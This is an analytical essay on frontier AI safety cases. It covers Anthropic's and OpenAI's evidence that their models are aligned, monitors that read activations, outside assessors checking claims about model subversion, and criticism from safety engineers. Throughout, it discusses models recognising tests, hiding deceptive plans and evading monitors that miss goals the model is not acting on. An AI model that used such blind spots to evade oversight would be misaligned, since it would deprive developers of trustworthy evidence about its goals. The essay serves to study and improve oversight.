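Some inabilities do bear on alignment. If a model can't recognise tests, or can't plan a deception without writing the plan down, its behaviour in tests is a better guide to its goals. This supports the behavioural leg's assumption that behaviour in tests reflects the model's goals, but it doesn't add a separate leg. The support is lost once models acquire those abilities, which is when it is most needed.

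### Anthropic's assessments of its models

Anthropic claimed in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was "low". Because this is a claim about risk, both evidence about the models' goals and limits on what they can do could support it.

Most of Anthropic's evidence about its models' goals is behavioural, and none of it is mathematical proof. The behavioural evidence comes from automated audits, tests by outside organisations and incidents. Anthropic also examines the models' internals, using tools that translate activations into text and experiments that suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested.

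Anthropic has mostly used interpretability to interpret behaviour, so its interpretability and behavioural evidence are less independent than they appear. For Claude Opus 5, the investigator with access to the model's internals mainly read transcripts that behavioural monitors had already flagged. An assessor can rely on the results of the suppression experiments only if both the tests and the suppression are sound.

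Suppose the tests have a 90% chance of exposing a dangerous goal in a model that does not recognise them as tests, and suppression has an independent 80% chance of removing that recognition. The argument needs both, so it has a 72% chance of working. If these were instead two separate legs with the same chances, there would be a 98% chance that at least one worked. To count as a separate leg, an interpretability study would have to look for dangerous goals in models that behave well, and researchers would need some idea of how many such goals it misses.

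Anthropic does investigate dependence. It studied one common cause directly in the suppression experiments, and it has also tested whether Claude models grade Claude's own transcripts too leniently. The wider problem, that one company produces most of the evidence, is harder for that company to study.

Outsiders have checked Anthropic's work in two ways. AISI, METR and Frontier Design added evidence by testing the model behind Mythos 5.2. METR also reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, a review that Redwood Research cites as an example of outsiders examining a company's claims about its level of risk. Such a review resembles the nuclear practice of having separate teams judge the same evidence, and neither can fill a gap in that evidence.

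### OpenAI's case for a training run

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI wants developers to write a structured safety argument before they start a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The argument therefore addresses whether the training run is safe enough to start, not whether a finished system is safe.

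The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the three parts of the argument as alignment, containment and monitoring. Alignment concerns whether the model is trustworthy, and it is the only part that supports a claim about the model's goals. Containment and monitoring are forms of control. Each of the three can prevent some harm even if the others fail, so the case that the training run is safe does not rest on just one of them.

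The alignment evidence appears to be entirely behavioural. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists backtesting, worst-case stress tests, alignment tests run separately from training, and checks on whether models recognise or game their evaluations. A model that reliably recognised tests could pass most of these.

OpenAI uses evidence from models' internals mainly for monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it produces. The classifiers pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring system adds about 20% to the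 cost of running the models it monitors.

A long record with no alerts from these classifiers would also be some evidence about a model's goals, but with the same weakness as any clean probe result. A classifier can be very useful for stopping break-ins and still give an assessor little evidence about a goal that the model isn't acting on.

Two of the requirements address common causes of failure. One is that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI had earlier shown to some graders by accident. The other is that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block progress if exceeded. Such a threshold could backfire if developers retrained a model until it stopped mentioning tests but still recognised them.

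### Who has to disagree

Several senior managers review the safety argument, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes are not all held at one level of management.

The vetoes help if one manager is careless or too eager to proceed, but they help less if the document leaves something out, because all the managers read the same document. IT之家 adds that the managers who lead a run should answer for its safety argument and for any incidents, including in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take the argument seriously, though it may tempt them to play down an incident.

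OpenAI's list also includes "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, someone imagines that a plan has already failed and explains how. thezvi doesn't specify who has to write the dissent, which matters because an engineer on the training team knows the details but probably shares the team's assumptions, and may want the run to start on time. Someone outside the team would be more likely to question whether the alignment tests resemble real use.

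Bloomfield and Littlewood's separate teams also judged the same evidence, but each team assessed the claim independently, whereas a dissenter has to argue against it. Having a dissenter may be better for finding flaws, because the dissenter can describe how the run might go wrong without first concluding that it is unsafe. But it is a worse measure of confidence, because a dissenter will always find something to write, and managers may learn to expect a dissent and approve the run anyway.

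Barrett and colleagues recommend that some of the challengers be "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, whose explicit job would be to find mistakes in the developer's reasoning.

### When OpenAI relies on alignment

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI admits that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore relies heavily on containment during training, and now runs frontier training without live internet access. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training than before.

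Safety depends more on a model's alignment once employees start using it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, they can then give it access to more of the internet, Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Much of the evidence about the model's behaviour comes from an environment where it had no such access.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, so the review before internal use has to rely largely on what the model did under tighter restrictions.

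OpenAI also measures *monitorability*, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. An assessor could use this to judge how strongly a transcript with nothing suspicious in it supports the claim that the model behaved well, although researchers can measure monitorability only for bad actions they know about.

In August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations, partly to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", Help Net Security reports. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether the combined protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions.

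### How the outside assessors' claims fit together

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments it describes as "complementing our safety cases". The four claims that Apollo will assess, which thezvi quotes, are the clearest published example so far of an argument about what a model is disposed to do. They have different roles:

| Claim | Where the evidence would mainly come from | Role in the argument |
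|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records | A leg about how the developer made the model |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | Behaviour in tests | A leg about the finished model |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Behaviour in use | A leg about the finished model |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Written reasoning and monitors | Support for the two behavioural claims |

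This is close to the structure nuclear inspectors used for Sizewell B, with one leg about production and another about the product. The claim about training is probably the most independent, because a model can't make it look true by behaving well during a test. It is also the least direct evidence of alignment, because training might produce a bad goal even if nobody can find an incentive for it in the records, just as good engineers can write a faulty program.

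The claim about detectable reasoning does not support the case for alignment on its own. A model might have many bad intentions that would be easy to detect, so the claim is evidence about the model's goals only once someone has looked for those intentions and failed to find them.

Goodfire's interpretability researchers will add evidence from the models' internals. They will work inside OpenAI, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. If they looked for signs of subversion without first seeing which behaviour OpenAI's own monitors had flagged, their results could support Apollo's claims more independently.

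Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. These are reasonable protections for the reader, although thezvi objects that the access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

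### How sure each part has to be

A published argument may contain dozens of claims, and most of them have to be true together. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, to a small part of an inability argument about cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but an assessor would need to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this level for claims that involve predicting the future, and they expect a complete safety case to be harder still.

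If an argument depends on seven independent components, each held with 95% confidence, confidence in its conclusion is only about 70%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that supporting the same claim with several diverse sub-arguments might raise that confidence, but they do not work out an example.

They draw three recommendations from this:

1. As models become more dangerous, developers should assess confidence with a systematic method such as Assurance 2.0. The figures are hard to justify, but the work of producing them makes the safety case better.
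2. Someone should write guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases, because they know of none. Standards for aircraft software and car electronics already tell engineers how much assurance work a given level of risk requires.
3. People from outside the company should take part in the search for reasons to doubt the case.

They also suggest that a developer could decide which doubts to investigate first by considering how much each doubt could lower confidence, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to prove correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. When the conclusion is that a system is aligned, these criteria would often put doubts about common causes first.

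Barrett and colleagues' proposal for estimating the probabilities is less convincing. In the Delphi method, several experts make estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise their answers. Barrett and colleagues use language models as the experts, so that other people can repeat the process and read the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be inaccurate, because if the models share a blind spot, they will agree on the wrong figure each time.

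### The criticism from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. Papers on frontier AI justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues say this justification no longer applies if developers don't use those industries' methods.

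Their main complaint is that many AI proposals call for a safety case only once a model is finished, to decide whether it is safe to deploy. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and the tests before release are only one part of the safety case. On this view, a developer should treat a deceptively aligned model as a hazard from the start, and record which training choices might make one more or less likely.

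Feakins and colleagues also found a claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" supported directly by evidence, with no argument in between. The same claim appears in the template that Barrett and colleagues worked with. In a case about goals, the missing argument is where the developer would state the linking assumption. If a developer writes "the model is aligned" and lists clean test results underneath, a reviewer can't see that the conclusion depends on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it.

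The danger they describe is "paper safety", in which people fill in the safety case as a form to confirm a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues attribute a related worry to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, that safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

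OpenAI's September guidelines address part of this criticism by requiring a developer to write the argument before training and explain how it will review the data and graders. But they cover only one stage of training, and Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case by stage because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. OpenAI's November account covers the later stages, and an assessor would want to see how its evidence from each stage supports a single argument.

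OpenAI attributes the difference to the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is challenging to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Buhl and colleagues likewise thought in 2024 that the methods were at an early stage and that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

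This reason is partly right. An aircraft engineer knows how a thicker part changes the risk of a fracture, while an AI developer often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's goals. So an argument based on careful development supports less confidence in a model than in an engine, even if the developer follows the older industries' methods closely. But even if a model's abilities are unpredictable, its developer can still write down the assumption that connects a test to a claim about goals, and name who has to argue against the claim.
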